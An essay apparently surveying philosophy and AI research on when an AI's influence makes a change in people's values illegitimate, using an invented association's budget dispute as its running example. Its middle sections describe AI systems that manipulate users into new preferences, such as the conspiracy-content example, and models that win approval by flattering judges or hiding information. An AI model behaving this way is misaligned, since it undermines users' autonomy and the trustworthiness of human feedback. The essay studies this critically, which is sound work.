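# When AI Influence Makes a Change of Values Illegitimate: Autonomy, Adaptive Preferences and Manipulation

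## What a negotiated AI target is, and how a change of values can alter it

AI alignment is the field concerned with making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. In the simplest case, one system serves one person, but a system may also act for many people who disagree, such as the members of a charity or the partners in a joint venture. The people or groups whose values a shared AI should serve are its *principals*. A *negotiated target* is a goal that principals who disagree settle on and give to their shared AI.

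An agreement of this kind can go out of date because people's values change. They may change partly because of the AI itself, if the principals talk to it every day or take its advice. If some principals come to hold new values in this way and ask the others to revise the agreement, the others have to decide whether the new values carry the same authority as the old ones. Philosophers have worked on the underlying problem for decades, mostly without computers in mind, in work on autonomy, adaptive preferences and manipulation. But their theories are about people's values, and an AI acts on a target, so the first question is how values get into a target and where a change of values can alter it.

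### Preferences, values and weights

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish several kinds of goals that people might give an AI. A psychological target consists of what people prefer. A procedural target is the outcome of a procedure, such as a referendum. A normative target is a moral aim, such as benefiting all sentient beings. A negotiated target is procedural and takes the principals' values as input, so a change in those values can change the target. An instruction to benefit all sentient beings, by contrast, would stay the same if the principals changed their minds.

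A *preference* is a comparative attitude, such as wanting the town to repair its old chapel rather than plant a wood. A *value* is the standard or concern behind the preference, for instance that old buildings deserve care. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence about a value but not a substitute for it. Different values can lead to the same preference, since someone else may want the chapel repaired because it brings in tourists. A preference can also change while the value stays the same. A person who learns that the chapel is beyond repair may switch to the wood but care about old buildings as much as before.

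A principal's *weight* is how much their values count in the negotiated target. Moral views can have weights too. For example, an agreement might give environmental concern a fifth of the total weight without naming anyone who holds it.

### Weighted sums and moral parliaments

The simplest way to combine several parties' values is to add them up. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for outcomes the party prefers. If party $i$ has utility function $U_i$ and weight $w_i$, the AI multiplies each party's utility by its weight, adds up the results for all $n$ parties, and pursues whichever outcome $x$ makes the total largest:

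$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i(x)$$

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this form. If the AI and all the principals satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, the principals agree about how likely things are, and the AI prefers one prospect to another whenever every principal does, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a risk-neutral decision-maker who did not know which person she would turn out to be should assume an equal chance of being each one.

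Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a weighted sum of utilities is a good model of agreement. The weights are meaningful only if the parties' utilities share a common scale, since doubling every number in $U_1$ doubles party 1's influence even if $w_1$ stays the same. They think comparing people's utilities in this way needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. They would prefer that the affected parties negotiate standards for each role an AI plays, much as road users have rules of the road. The objection is strong against a scheme for running the whole world, but weaker against a small group dividing a budget, because the parties can agree on a scale.

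Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that weights can also move for reasons unrelated to anyone's values. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer that policy in advance. No constant pair of weights, applied after the robot sees the cake, produces this policy. The robot has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot observes. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. The owners have in effect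 placed a bet, without either changing what they care about. Because their values stay the same and both accepted the rule beforehand, the example is a poor model for cases where some principals come to want different things and ask for new terms.

The other simple form is a *moral parliament*, in which moral views hold seats in proportion to their support and their delegates bargain over decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006, for a single person who cannot decide between moral theories. Each theory gets imaginary delegates according to the person's *credence*, or degree of belief, in it. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Its delegates bargain as though a lottery would pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to trade. In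 fact, the option with the most votes wins.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner, and her moral views are represented in a parliament of a hundred seats. Forty seats go to the view that only human welfare matters, thirty to a view that also counts other vertebrates, ten to a view that counts all animals, and twenty to a flat prohibition on pork. The largest bloc wants the pork pie, while linguine with clams is acceptable to the most seats, fifty. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry because nobody objects to it strongly, though it is not the first choice of many delegates. They do not derive this outcome; it is their judgement about how the bargaining would go. They do give a geometrical argument for how bargaining differs from maximising a weighted sum. A weighted sum favours options at the extremes, and some middling options that everyone could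 tolerate would not be selected under any choice of weights.

Kira's parliament represents the views of one person. For it to represent a group, its seats have to be read as numbers of people. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) takes this step for AI by treating credence in a moral theory as a stand-in for the proportion of people who favour it, and using those proportions as weights. It would also lower the weight of a theory that relies on forecasting consequences when a robot has too little time or computing power to forecast them well, even if most people support that theory. So here too, the weights can change while everyone's values stay the same.

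### Two routes from values to target

A change of values can alter the target in two ways. One is a *changed request*, in which a party keeps its weight but asks for something different. In the sum, $U_i$ changes and $w_i$ does not, and in the parliament the same delegates have new instructions. Suppose a preservation society with half the weight in an agreement comes to think that ancient orchards are as much a part of the past as churches are, and asks the AI to spend part of the society's share on them. The other parties keep their weights, but the change may still affect them, since environmentalists can bargain more easily with a society that cares about orchards.

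The other route is *reweighting*, which means changing the weights after the agreement because values have changed. It is possible only where the weights depend on something that changes when values change, such as head counts or degrees of belief. By contrast, if two companies have weights of 60 and 40 because one of them paid 60% of the cost of the system, a later change in either company's values does not affect the split. Choosing a basis for the weights therefore also means choosing how exposed the agreement will be to whatever later shapes people's opinions, including the AI.

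### An invented example: a hundred members and a hundred units of money

The following case is invented. An association has a hundred members, who share an AI. Each year the AI divides 100 units of money among three causes: heritage, growth and ecology. The members agreed that it should divide the money in proportion to each cause's supporters. At the time of the agreement 50 members supported heritage, 30 supported growth and 20 supported ecology, so the AI paid out 50, 30 and 20 units. The members then used the AI for a year. By the end of it twelve members had moved from heritage to ecology. A recount gives:

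| Cause | Supporters at the agreement | Supporters a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage | 50 | 38 |
| Growth | 30 | 30 |
| Ecology | 20 | 32 |

Ecology, which had the fewest supporters, now has more than growth, although no supporter of growth has changed sides. The ecology supporters ask for a new division based on the new numbers. Some of the remaining heritage supporters object. The example omits why the twelve moved, because many different histories could have produced the same table.

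The proportional rule has a close parallel in the literature on moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a donor, Jane, who cannot decide between a moral theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should split her money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They also show that literal splitting sometimes fails. Some acts, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, cannot be divided. Splitting can also produce the outcome that both theories rank last. Suppose ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and half-blocking both shafts would kill them all. Dividing the bricks between two theories that favour blocking different shafts would then kill every animal. And a donor who gives equally to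 a fertility programme and a contraception programme may achieve nothing overall. Because of such problems, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the literal rule with a bargaining procedure. These problems do not arise in the association's case, where by stipulation money divides easily and the three causes neither help nor hinder one another.

A weighted sum gives the same division only on certain assumptions about utility. Let $h$, $g$ and $e$ be the units that go to heritage, growth and ecology. If every extra unit is worth as much to a cause's supporters as the one before, the AI maximises $50h + 30g + 20e$ and gives heritage all 100 units. This is the pull towards extremes that Newberry and Ord object to. If extra units are worth less and less, and utility is logarithmic, the AI maximises $50\ln h + 30\ln g + 20\ln e$. At the maximum, one more unit must be worth the same wherever it goes,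 so $50/h = 30/g = 20/e$. Since the total is 100, the division is 50, 30 and 20. The members need not accept this mathematics to adopt the proportional rule as a fair compromise.

The example also shows that the two routes can be two descriptions of one event. Suppose the principals are the hundred individual members, each with a weight of one hundredth, and that supporters of the same cause have the same utility function: $H$ for heritage, $G$ for growth, $E$ for ecology. Adding up the members gives

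$$0.50H + 0.30G + 0.20E \quad\text{at the agreement, and}\quad 0.38H + 0.30G + 0.32E \quad\text{a year later.}$$

Each member's weight is still one hundredth, but twelve members have changed their request, so the weight of heritage has dropped by twelve points and that of ecology has risen by twelve. An ecology supporter can correctly point to the members' equal weights, and a heritage supporter to the shift between causes, but neither fact settles whether the association should act on the recount. Since the agreement divides money between causes, the relevant weights are those of the causes, and a new division based on the recount would be a reweighting.

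### The question the example raises

The question is which ways of coming to hold the new value would give the other members good reason to refuse a new division of the money based on the recount.

Whether ecology is the better cause is a separate question. A heritage supporter who suspects that ecology matters more might still object to how the twelve came round to it, and an ecology supporter might concede that some of the new recruits should not count. Dale and Saad give the example of believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovering that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The discovery takes away your justification for the belief, although the belief might still be true by luck. They suggest that something similar could apply to an AI's target. If discredited thinking about insiders and outsiders had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences,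 a procedure for combining preferences might have grounds to leave theirs out.

Their standard is whether the process that produced a value tracks the truth. That fits a scheme whose weights express confidence that a view is correct, because a conviction that came from a pill adds no evidence. It fits the association less well, because there the weights reflect how many people hold each view, and members have a say without having to show that their opinions are reliable. The more relevant doubt in that case is whether the value is really the member's own.

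Philosophers treat that doubt as a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes personal autonomy, roughly, as living by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not result from manipulative or distorting outside forces. Three tests make this idea more specific. The philosopher John Christman asks whether the person would repudiate the value on reflecting on how they came to have it. The social theorist Jon Elster's account of *adaptive preferences* picks out preferences that have shifted, without the person intending it, to fit the available options. Theories of *manipulation* concern the influence itself. On these theories, influence is objectionable when it is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and works by a defective route, though theorists disagree about what the defect is.

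## Why a change of values is judged by how it came about

In the association's dispute over the recount, heritage supporters can appeal to what the members wanted when they made the agreement, and ecology supporters to what the members want now. No rule that simply favours one set of values, such as "the original values count" or "the latest values count", works well. This is true even in the much simpler case of one person and one AI, where nobody has to weigh the claims of different people.

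### An AI that can change what a person wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard description of an AI's decisions, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the state changes, and a *reward function* scores the step. The AI looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, written $\theta$, which includes whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

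Different cognitive states may now give the same action very different scores, so it can be unclear which policy is best. Let $\Theta$ be the set of cognitive states the person could reach, $H$ the number of steps, $s_t$ the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the AI's action. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a particular $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected value of

$$R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_\theta(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

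A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. Whatever policy the AI follows, at least one of the person's possible selves would prefer a different one. In this definition, each self scores the whole course of events, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. This is realistic, since people do have views about how others should treat them if they later develop dementia or join a cult.

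The main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step an AI either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives −100 to every step at which the AI shows him the content and 10 to every step at which it does nothing. Influenced Bob gives 100 to every step with the content and −100 to every step without it. (The do-nothing scores come from another example in the paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.) If Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts for ten steps, the totals are:

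| The AI's policy | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total | Total as Bob feels it at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do nothing | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show the content | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show it, even if he has stopped being one, so it is unclear what the AI should do.

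The last column gives Bob's total satisfaction, with each step scored by the values he holds at that step. An AI that maximises this total will influence him. It loses 100 on the first step, because natural Bob still dislikes the content, and gains 100 on each of the other nine. Over $H$ steps, constant influence yields $100(H-1)-100$ and doing nothing yields $10H$. Doing nothing yields more over two steps (20 against 0), but influence yields more over three (100 against 30), and the gap widens from there. The AI has no false beliefs about Bob and no goal except his satisfaction. It influences him because he is easier to satisfy once his values have changed.

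Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to that of recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which count clicks and other engagement as they happen. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions, where a person who changes from the first to the second cannot change back. If the person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy will cause the change, provided the AI plans far enough ahead.

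Making the AI plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. It protects Bob if the AI plans no more than two steps ahead, but it makes other kinds of influence worse. For example, an AI that considers only the next step will keep recommending clickbait because clickbait pleases users for a moment, and the AI doesn't account for their later loss of trust in its recommendations.

Bob's total is higher as a conspiracy theorist, at 800 against 100, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the totals are meaningful only if satisfaction adds up over time and the two Bobs score on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised the problem of finding a common scale for different people's utilities, and here the same problem arises within one person's life. A defender of the total could say that natural Bob has misreported his scores, and that his score for the first step should reflect everything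 that follows from it. Over ten steps, that score would have to be below −800 to make doing nothing the better policy. But if natural Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, influenced Bob may do the same, and neither has any reason to stop.

### Letting one self decide

An AI that serves a person's initial values, rather than their felt satisfaction, can keep them from changing even when they otherwise would. If Bob is in his natural state when the AI learns his values, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy content at every step and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because a Bob whom the AI has kept in that state will say he wants to stay there. Carroll and colleagues also give the more ordinary example of Charlie, who uses a therapy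 chatbot. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers learn his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, though he would have come to question them in time.

Serving the initial values does not guarantee that they survive, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has the ambition to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI that serves his initial values will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores it −10 at every step. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because it still uses the scores he gave before his values changed.

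Judging by a person's final values is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight, but the AI can affect what those final values are. If Bob's final values set the score, influencing him is optimal even when there is only one step, because he would give that step 100 after seeing the content and 10 if the AI did nothing. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, resembles this objective because people judge responses after reading them. Without special precautions,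 a model may learn to win approval by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

The association would face the same problem if it followed every recount. Suppose its AI aimed to maximise the members' final satisfaction with the division. The easiest way might be to talk all hundred members into supporting the same cause, and the association would then follow a recount that reflected the AI's persuasion.

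A subtler proposal is to use the "natural" values, meaning those the person would have come to hold if the AI had done nothing. This allows for change, since people's values change without any AI. But it rules out help that would improve a person's values beyond what they would have reached alone, which is a large part of what a tutor or therapist is for. It also permits some harmful influence. Without the AI, Derek never becomes a poet and so never learns to hate it. His natural values remain the ambitious ones, so an AI that serves them still pushes him into poetry. The course of events without the AI may not be good either, because a newspaper or a domineering parent can also distort someone's values. A stricter variant bars the AI from altering the natural development of the person's values. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, an AI under that restriction can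 do no better than an AI that does nothing.

### Asking every possible self to approve

Another approach is to avoid choosing between the selves and look for policies to which none of them objects. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reachable self scores it at least as highly as inaction. With $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total that self $\theta$ gives to policy $\pi$, the condition is

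$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. This still allows influence that every self welcomes. For example, if a student would prefer taking a course to not taking it before, during and after the course, the AI may teach it.

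For Bob, only inaction meets the condition. Any policy that ever shows him the content gives natural Bob a lower total than doing nothing, and one self's objection is enough to rule a policy out. Influenced Bob objects to inaction just as strongly, since he scores ten steps of it at −1,000, but inaction is the baseline and passes automatically. The condition is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it favors the status quo when the selves disagree sharply, whether or not the status quo is better.

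For the association, the condition would mean that no reweighting could go ahead unless the twelve members' former selves approved. They supported heritage, so they would presumably refuse to take money away from it. Former selves would likewise object to almost any change of mind, including one that followed years of careful thought. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is often too conservative. They add that when it permits only inaction, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

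One could still treat one self as authoritative, perhaps an idealised one who is well informed and free of bias. This works if the choice is correct, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could make it reliably. Designers would need either an accurate theory of all the ways people's feedback misrepresents what they truly want, or a way to put the person into ideal conditions before asking. Philosophers who have tried to specify such conditions have made them very demanding, and Roderick Firth's ideal observer has to be omniscient. A person also may not have one true reward function behind the changing ones.

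### The same numbers for a welcome change

Choosing a formula is only part of the difficulty. In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. Tired Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Energised Diana rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, even for steps when she is tired and would not want the nudge.

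Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Yet many people who think the AI should respect natural Bob will think it should listen to energised Diana, because she is closer to the person Diana wants to be. If they are right about both, no general rule that looks only at the scores and how actions change them can be right about both, because it has to treat the two cases alike. It will either leave Diana on the couch to protect natural Bob, or turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist to get Diana moving.

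Carroll and colleagues allow that Diana might have good reason to want some peace and that the nudge might be paternalistic. Their argument requires only that the right answers could differ in two situations with the same structure.

One could object that the model leaves things out, and that a fuller description would include whatever makes Bob's case different from Diana's, so a rule could take it into account. Carroll and colleagues partly agree, but they think it unrealistic to expect designers to elicit everything relevant from people and turn it into scores. The objection seems correct, but it does not rescue any of the rules above, since they all use only the scores and transitions. It does show that a better answer has to depend on something the scores and transitions omit.

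Judging a change of values by the content of the new values is close to useless for a negotiated target, because the principals disagree about content. If the association had to decide whether ecology is a better cause than heritage before it could decide whether to act on the recount, it would be back where it was before its members compromised. The test may be sensible for a single person with a trusted adviser. It would perhaps let the AI encourage exercise, which is good for people, but not conspiracy theories, which are mostly false.

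The other way to judge a change of values is by how it happened. Diana presumably chose to use a personal trainer and can switch it off, whereas Bob never asked for anything. People who disagree about heritage and ecology may still agree on which ways of changing a member's mind are fair, much as rival parties can agree on the rules of an election. Process is therefore the more promising basis for agreement, although people may disagree about that too.

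### Ammann's three jazz lovers

Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, has developed the idea furthest in the context of AI. She calls a *value change* legitimate if the process that produced it meets the relevant standards, whether or not the new values are good. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where the legitimacy of an institution depends on its procedures. One reason to judge the process is that judging the result requires values to judge it by, and those are what the change has altered. Ammann allows for grey areas and degrees of legitimacy.

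Her argument uses three people who all come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by jazz at first and dozes off at a concert a friend takes him to, but he suspects the music has a value he cannot yet hear. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles to concentrate at first, but eventually he loves jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it, and she comes to love it too. Most people will see something wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's. Since both end up with the same love of jazz, the difference cannot lie in the value they acquired.

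Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change of values by two features of the process. The first is how far the person directed the change. Daniel set out to learn for his own reasons, while the cult worked on Elsa's psychology. The second is whether the person could slow, stop or redirect the change. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods steadily weakened her ability to leave.

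Finley's case is harder. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system suggests many videos about its joys. Within weeks Finley is obsessed with the music, going to concerts and reading books. Finley did not set out to learn anything. The company's economic interests probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back. But nobody drugged Finley, and the platform weakened Finley's control much less than the cult weakened Elsa's. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

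That seems a fair description of Finley, but it leaves the account without an answer in the kind of case that matters for AI. It is unclear how much it counts against a change that the person did not start it. Many lasting interests begin by accident, as when a friend drags someone to a concert, and few people would call them illegitimate. It is also unclear whether the company's motives matter in themselves or only through their effects on Finley's control, and how much weight to give an ability to stop that a person never uses. Finley could have closed the app, but that ability may not count for much if the videos were so engaging that Finley was unlikely ever to want to.

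A change can also have one of these features without the other. Someone who deliberately begins a course of treatment that is dangerous to abandon halfway directs the start of the process but cannot correct its course. Ammann describes her account as a starting point and accepts that demanding legitimacy will sometimes block a change for the better. She would oppose pressing a button that made everyone in the world opposed to war, unless the process behind the button somehow respected everyone's part in the change.

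The association can at least use the account to decide what to find out. A member who asked the AI for the best case for each side, read about the subject for several months and then moved to ecology has a history that resembles Daniel's. A member who moved after the AI had brought up damaged wetlands unprompted in every conversation for a year is closer to Finley.

### Preferences about how preferences change

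Ammann's features describe the process from outside, but one might instead ask what the person thinks of it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of attitude in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, as when someone with sexist instincts wishes to be rid of them. A *preference-change preference* is about how one's preferences come to be what they are. A man might want to like classical music but not want to acquire the taste through hypnosis.

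This gives one way to tell Bob and Diana apart. If Diana wants to be pushed when she is tired and Bob does not want to be fed propaganda, their preferences about change differ even though their scores are the same. Carroll and colleagues name the lack of such preferences as a limitation of their model. A reward function in the model can score a nudge, but it cannot separately represent approval or disapproval of moving from one reward function to another.

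Franklin and colleagues point out that law and policy already contain rules of this kind. A draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour in a harmful way. Franklin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence violates autonomy because a person unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why they have the preference. He considers deliberate learning acceptable, but not manipulation or induced addiction.

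Meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, also bear on the idealised self. Many theories hold that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have after calm and fully informed reflection. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel most themselves in emotional moments, so a theorist who insists on calm decides for them which state reveals their true preferences. The ideal conditions therefore depend on how the person thinks preferences should be formed. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, which seems right. For example, a mild wish to enjoy opera is a poor reason to take football away from someone who loves it.

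The weakness of the approach is that influence can change these preferences too. Elsa may now believe that the cult's methods are the best way to learn to love anything. If we judge the process by her present view, the cult's influence again counts as legitimate. If we judge it by her earlier view, the proposal looks like a return to initial values, with the same danger of lock-in. That danger is smaller here, because a rule against secret persuasion limits how a person's mind may change but not what they may come to think. Principals could agree on such rules when they set up a shared AI, before it has influenced anyone.

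### Aspiration and transformative experience

Daniel was an easy case because he wanted to change. But he did not yet value jazz, so he could not have fully understood the reason for his efforts. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this way of coming to value something *aspiration* and argues that it is rational. The aspirant acts on what she calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel's hunch that he was missing something was a reason of this kind.

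Aspiration causes trouble for any test that relies on the person's starting values. Daniel at first prefers to stay at home, and an AI that served that preference would never have suggested the second concert. Aspiration also complicates Ammann's idea of correcting course. Someone learning to appreciate difficult music has to discount their own boredom for a while, so wanting to stop does not always mean the process has gone wrong. A good teacher encourages the student to keep going, and the cult would say it does the same. If an AI planted Daniel's suspicion that he was missing something, every later step might look self-directed, and one would have to look further back to see the influence.

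L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experience* raises a different problem. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise, and also change what they care about. People cannot know beforehand what becoming a parent will be like, for example, and may have quite different priorities afterwards. It is hard to say whether the decision to have a child is rational, because they may acquire the values that would justify it only after they have made it.

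Parenthood largely lacks Ammann's second feature, since nobody can reverse it or steer much of what it does to them. Yet few people would call parents' values illegitimate. The choice to become a parent can't fully explain this, because people also become parents by accident, and it would be harsh to tell them that their love for their children is not really theirs. An account of legitimacy therefore cannot require self-direction and the power to change course. More plausibly, lacking either is a reason for suspicion, and the suspicion is strongest where someone else has taken the control that the person lost. That is true of Elsa, whom the cult deliberately set out to control, but not of the accidental parent.

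### The cost of holding people to their past values

An AI can also do wrong by preventing a legitimate change of values, which is a risk if designers respond to these difficulties by making it stick to what its user has always wanted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) gives some idea of the harm by modelling simulated users who each have a personal AI assistant.

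Each user's values are a point $V$ in a space of possible values. The assistant keeps a record $M$ of those values, which is a running average and so lags behind them. A third point, $E$, stands for the values that would serve the user best under current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. Leaving aside the influence of other people and random exploration, the equations are

$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M).$$

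Here $\dot V$ and $\dot M$ are the rates at which the user's values and the assistant's record change. The number $w$ measures how readily the user learns from conditions, $\lambda$ measures how fast the assistant updates its record, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that record. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", a term they acknowledge is unusual, but "pull" describes it better.

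Suppose conditions drift at a constant velocity $v$. In the long run the user and the record move at that velocity too, each some distance behind. Setting $\dot M = v$ in the second equation gives $V - M = v/\lambda$. Putting this into the first equation, with $\dot V = v$, gives the user's lag behind conditions:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the simulations' default settings, $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a user whose assistant exerts no pull lags behind conditions by as far as those conditions drift in 20 steps. A pull of 0.1 doubles the lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 120. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this model the combined error of user and assistant always grows with the pull, so any fixed positive pull adds error.

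The gap between the user and the record is $v/\lambda$, which does not depend on the pull. Users in the model rely on their assistant more when its record matches their own values, and they check neither against conditions. A strong pull can therefore leave both far behind conditions without giving the user any reason to stop relying on the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. In a simulation with a sudden, very large shift in conditions, users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while users with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

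The proposed remedy is to weaken the pull when the user is far from where conditions require them to be, and to restore it once they have caught up. Weakening the pull alone did not work well, because the assistant's record stayed near the old values and drew the user back after they had adapted. The assistant also had to update its record faster.

These results come from equations and simulations, with no data on real people. The model also defines $E$ as the right place for the user's values to be, which is a large assumption. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some real shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an AI that held people to their earlier values might be a useful defence against that erosion. Their model does not distinguish such a shift from a good one. Neither does the remedy, which requires the assistant to know how far the user is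 from $E$, when in practice it would have only indirect signs. The result is best read as a conditional claim that if people ought to make a change, an AI that holds them to their past values does them real harm, and they may not notice.

Giving some weight to each version of a person still requires judging how their values would change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should rest on a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. Tomašev and colleagues interpret their result as the harm done by giving all the weight to past selves. Pettigrew's approach might avoid that harm, but an AI may be able to affect which future selves there are. Influenced Bob is a future self whom the AI can bring into existence, and deciding how much he should count requires knowing how he would come about. *Constructive alignment*, another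 2026 proposal, in which an AI helps to govern how its user's preferences develop, raises the same question, because it needs a standard for developing them well.

A fixed division of the association's money would not influence anyone's opinions, but if all twelve members came to ecology the way Daniel came to jazz, keeping the old division would send twelve units a year to a cause they no longer support. If they came to it as Elsa did, the new division would give those twelve units to whoever had worked on the members. The totals in the recount are the same either way, so the members need a test they can apply to a person's history. John Christman's account of autonomy offers one based on the person's own reaction to that history.

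## Christman's test: would the person accept how the value was formed?

The simplest way to decide whether a value is a person's own is to ask whether the person endorses it now, regardless of how it was formed. On *present-endorsement accounts*, which take this approach, if the twelve members who moved to ecology are glad, on reflection, that they care about wetlands, then the value is theirs. John Christman developed his theory because he was dissatisfied with such accounts.

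### Endorsing one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the attitudes that Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. An addict's craving for a drug is a first-order desire, and his wish to be free of the craving is a second-order desire. Frankfurt's account centers on *volitions*, which are second-order desires for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. An addict who takes the drug but wishes a different desire had moved him is at odds with himself. If he is content to be moved by the craving, Frankfurt says he *identifies* with it, and Frankfurt's later work requires that identification to be wholehearted.

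Gerald Dworkin's account is similar. According to Knutzen's *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (2020), Dworkin takes autonomy to be a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. He adds that the person must have *procedural independence*, meaning that she exercises this capacity without coercion, manipulation and the like. So he concedes that her present attitude to her preferences is not enough for autonomy. But this leaves open the hard question of which influences take her independence away.

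Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, imagines a woman whose culture has drilled into her that women should be nothing more than humble companions to their husbands, however unhappy this makes them. She moves to a society that offers women many other ways to live. Her husband abuses her but tells her she can leave whenever she likes, and she stays, ignoring anyone who gives her reasons to go. Suppose her upbringing also made her wholeheartedly want to be a woman who puts her husband first. Then she endorses everything her culture made her want, and on a present-endorsement account her wish to stay must count as her own.

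Adding further levels of endorsement does not help because, as Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, higher-order desires may themselves be products of indoctrination. If each level needs approval from the one above, the approvals never end. Frankfurt ends them with wholeheartedness, but thorough conditioning can produce that too. The philosopher Taylor Cyr gives the example of someone who commits a terrible crime soon after being brainwashed into thinking it the best thing to do. He may have all the right second-order desires, but many people would hesitate to call him free.

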